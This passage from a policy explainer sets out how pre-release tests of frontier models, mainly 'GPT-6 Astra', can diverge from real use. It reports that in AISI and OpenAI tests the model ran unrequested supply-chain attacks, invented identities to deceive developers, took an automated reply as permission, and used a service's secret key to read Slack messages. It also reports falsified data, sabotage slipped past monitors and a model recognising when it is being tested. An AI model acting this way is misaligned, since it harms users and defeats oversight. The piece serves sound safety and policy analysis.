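The company decides how much time and computing capacity AISI and CAISI get to test a closed model before its release. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for its own evaluations.

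### What did AISI find in GPT-6 Astra?

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows how several of these problems can affect a single result. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such attacks, were off.

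According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to attack software outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

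Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, but 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each would produce exactly these percentages. The Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. These don't overlap, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It isn't clear why the two figures differ, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the interval for 60 in 499 is only 9% to 15%. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so it may have changed the scenario, the version of the model or what it counted as an attack.

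The wording of the instructions made an even bigger difference. The 12% came from instructions that didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, or 0.4%. OpenAI points out that the agents in AISI's July incident hadn't received explicit rules on how to use the internet either. Customers often give vague instructions, so the test with clearer instructions may underestimate how often attacks would happen in everyday use. A rate of 0.4% is also easy to miss, because a tester who did only 10 runs would see no attack 96% of the time.

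Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had recognised the reply as automated. A person at the keyboard might have said no, so the result is more worrying for an agent left running overnight than for one a developer is watching.

AISI showed that Astra, without its classifiers, sometimes carries out serious attacks that nobody requested, and does so more often than the earlier OpenAI models in this scenario. It did not establish how often the product would do this, because a test with the classifiers off can't measure how many attacks they would stop. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever a customer's version uses tools, and few customers give a model a nearly impossible hacking exercise.

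OpenAI's own results for more ordinary work look better. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step in a simulation. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra was supposed to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, but it took the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

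Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in routine coding and worse when it gets stuck on a hacking task. A software company would probably care more about the first result, but that result comes from OpenAI, which was testing its own product and used its own monitor to count the failures. To find out what happens in practice, an outside tester would need to repeat AISI's scenario with the standard safeguards on and examine records of real use.

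AISI based its scenario on attacks that models had already carried out. It acknowledged that this approach can't find new kinds of misconduct and called the search for them an urgent open question.

### When the model recognises the test

GPT-6 Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If the model attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, its attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

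But a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model that is harmless only when it takes its surroundings to be real could still do damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

In many other tests, a model might look better than it is because it recognises the test. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on AI welfare to see if it would falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence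 about Astra's intentions either way, partly because Apollo had so little time.

Ten thousand runs give a precise estimate of how Astra behaves in Apollo's test, but that estimate may still be wrong for situations that Astra takes to be real.

OpenAI tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affected its coding results. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, though it can't rule out awareness that the model never writes down.

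The problem is probably getting worse. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that without a change of course, people should assume future versions always know when somebody is testing them. The evidence doesn't go that far, since even at its highest setting GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test in only about half of Apollo's samples. But the assumption is sensible for testers who want to avoid false reassurance.

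Small clues can be enough for a model to recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Reasoning traces and white-box access help testers notice when a model suspects it is being tested. To keep it from suspecting this, they need more realistic tests, which are best drawn from real use. OpenAI built its simulation from its employees' conversations. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real conversation from each pair, that model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

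Government testers rarely have a model's usage logs. These contain customers' private conversations and trade secrets, so a company has good reasons not to hand them over. AISI and CAISI have no published right to them. The Commission could request the logs it needs to check compliance, but it would have to respect data protection law. A company could instead run a government's test on its own logs and return only the results, but the government would then have to trust the company to run the test properly.

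### Changes after the release

A test result can go out of date even if the tester had the right version. OpenAI warns in its system card that the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. So two people can find different scores for the same model, each of which was correct at its date.

Companies also change the safeguards. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes starting with conservative safeguards and adjusting them as it learns from real-world use. This is reasonable, because overly strict safeguards block harmless work and real attacks reveal weaknesses that testers missed. As a result, an early test may cover a product with stricter or weaker safeguards than the one people use six months later.

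A developer can put a model to a new use without changing its weights. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. AISI's pre-release tests covered the model but not this product. An always-on agent is more likely to be working when nobody is there to answer its questions, and in that situation Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

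To keep its findings current, a tester needs to know about important changes to the model and have a right to test it again. Only the Commission has such a right, under the Act's conditions, while AISI and CAISI depend on the companies' consent.

Testers can detect some changes to a public model without anyone's permission. AISI could run a fixed set of harmless questions on the public version of each major model every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. New system prompts would cause some false alarms, and the test would miss changes that affected only dangerous requests. But AISI would no longer depend entirely on the company to tell it that a model had changed.

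### Models that never go on sale

Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Staff may use these models with fewer safeguards and give them access to valuable systems, including the ones that train the next model. A test of the public product reveals little about the risks of this internal use.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its rules for using Astra internally. The model had to pass a test of its behaviour before anyone used it as a coding agent, and only some staff could use it at first. OpenAI also monitored all of Astra's tool use and set up alerts to people who could stop it. OpenAI paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

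OpenAI's results show why outsiders might want to check those monitors. In a simulated copy of its own systems, OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it. A specialised monitor that saw the full record caught almost every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice. Because Astra was following instructions, the test doesn't show that it would attempt sabotage by itself.

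In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, which it could do only because the companies gave it access. For a model that a company keeps for internal use, a tester would also need to know that the model exists, get access to it, and see records of what it has done. California comes closest to requiring such information, because large developers must send the state confidential risk summaries. In the EU, it is still open to dispute whether the Commission can examine a model before the company puts it on the market.

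### Who has the access to close each gap?

In the table, "in law" means that a government can demand the access and punish a refusal. "By consent" means that companies have given or agreed to give some access of this kind. The Commission can use its powers only under the conditions in the AI Act. The table omits state laws because none gives officials a right to test.

| Gap between test and use | Access that would help to close it | UK (AISI) | EU (Commission) | US federal government |
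|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version differs from the release | Proof that the weights are identical | None known | In law | None known |
| Safeguards, tools or computing budget differ | A safeguard-free version, plus the product as sold | By consent | In law | By consent |
| Weak elicitation understates ability | Reasoning traces, a larger budget and help from the company's engineers | By consent | In law, though engineers' help is uncertain | By consent, though access to reasoning is unconfirmed |
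| Too few runs | Enough time and computing capacity | By consent | In law | By consent |
| The model recognises the test | Reasoning traces, and usage logs for building realistic tests | Reasoning by consent; no known access to logs | In law, within data protection limits | None known |
| The model or its safeguards change after release | Notice of changes and a right to re-test | Re-tests by consent | Re-tests in law; notice mainly through the Code of Practice | Re-tests by consent |
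| The company uses models that it never releases | Access to the internal model and records of its use | By consent, if the company offers it | Disputed | By consent, if the company offers it |
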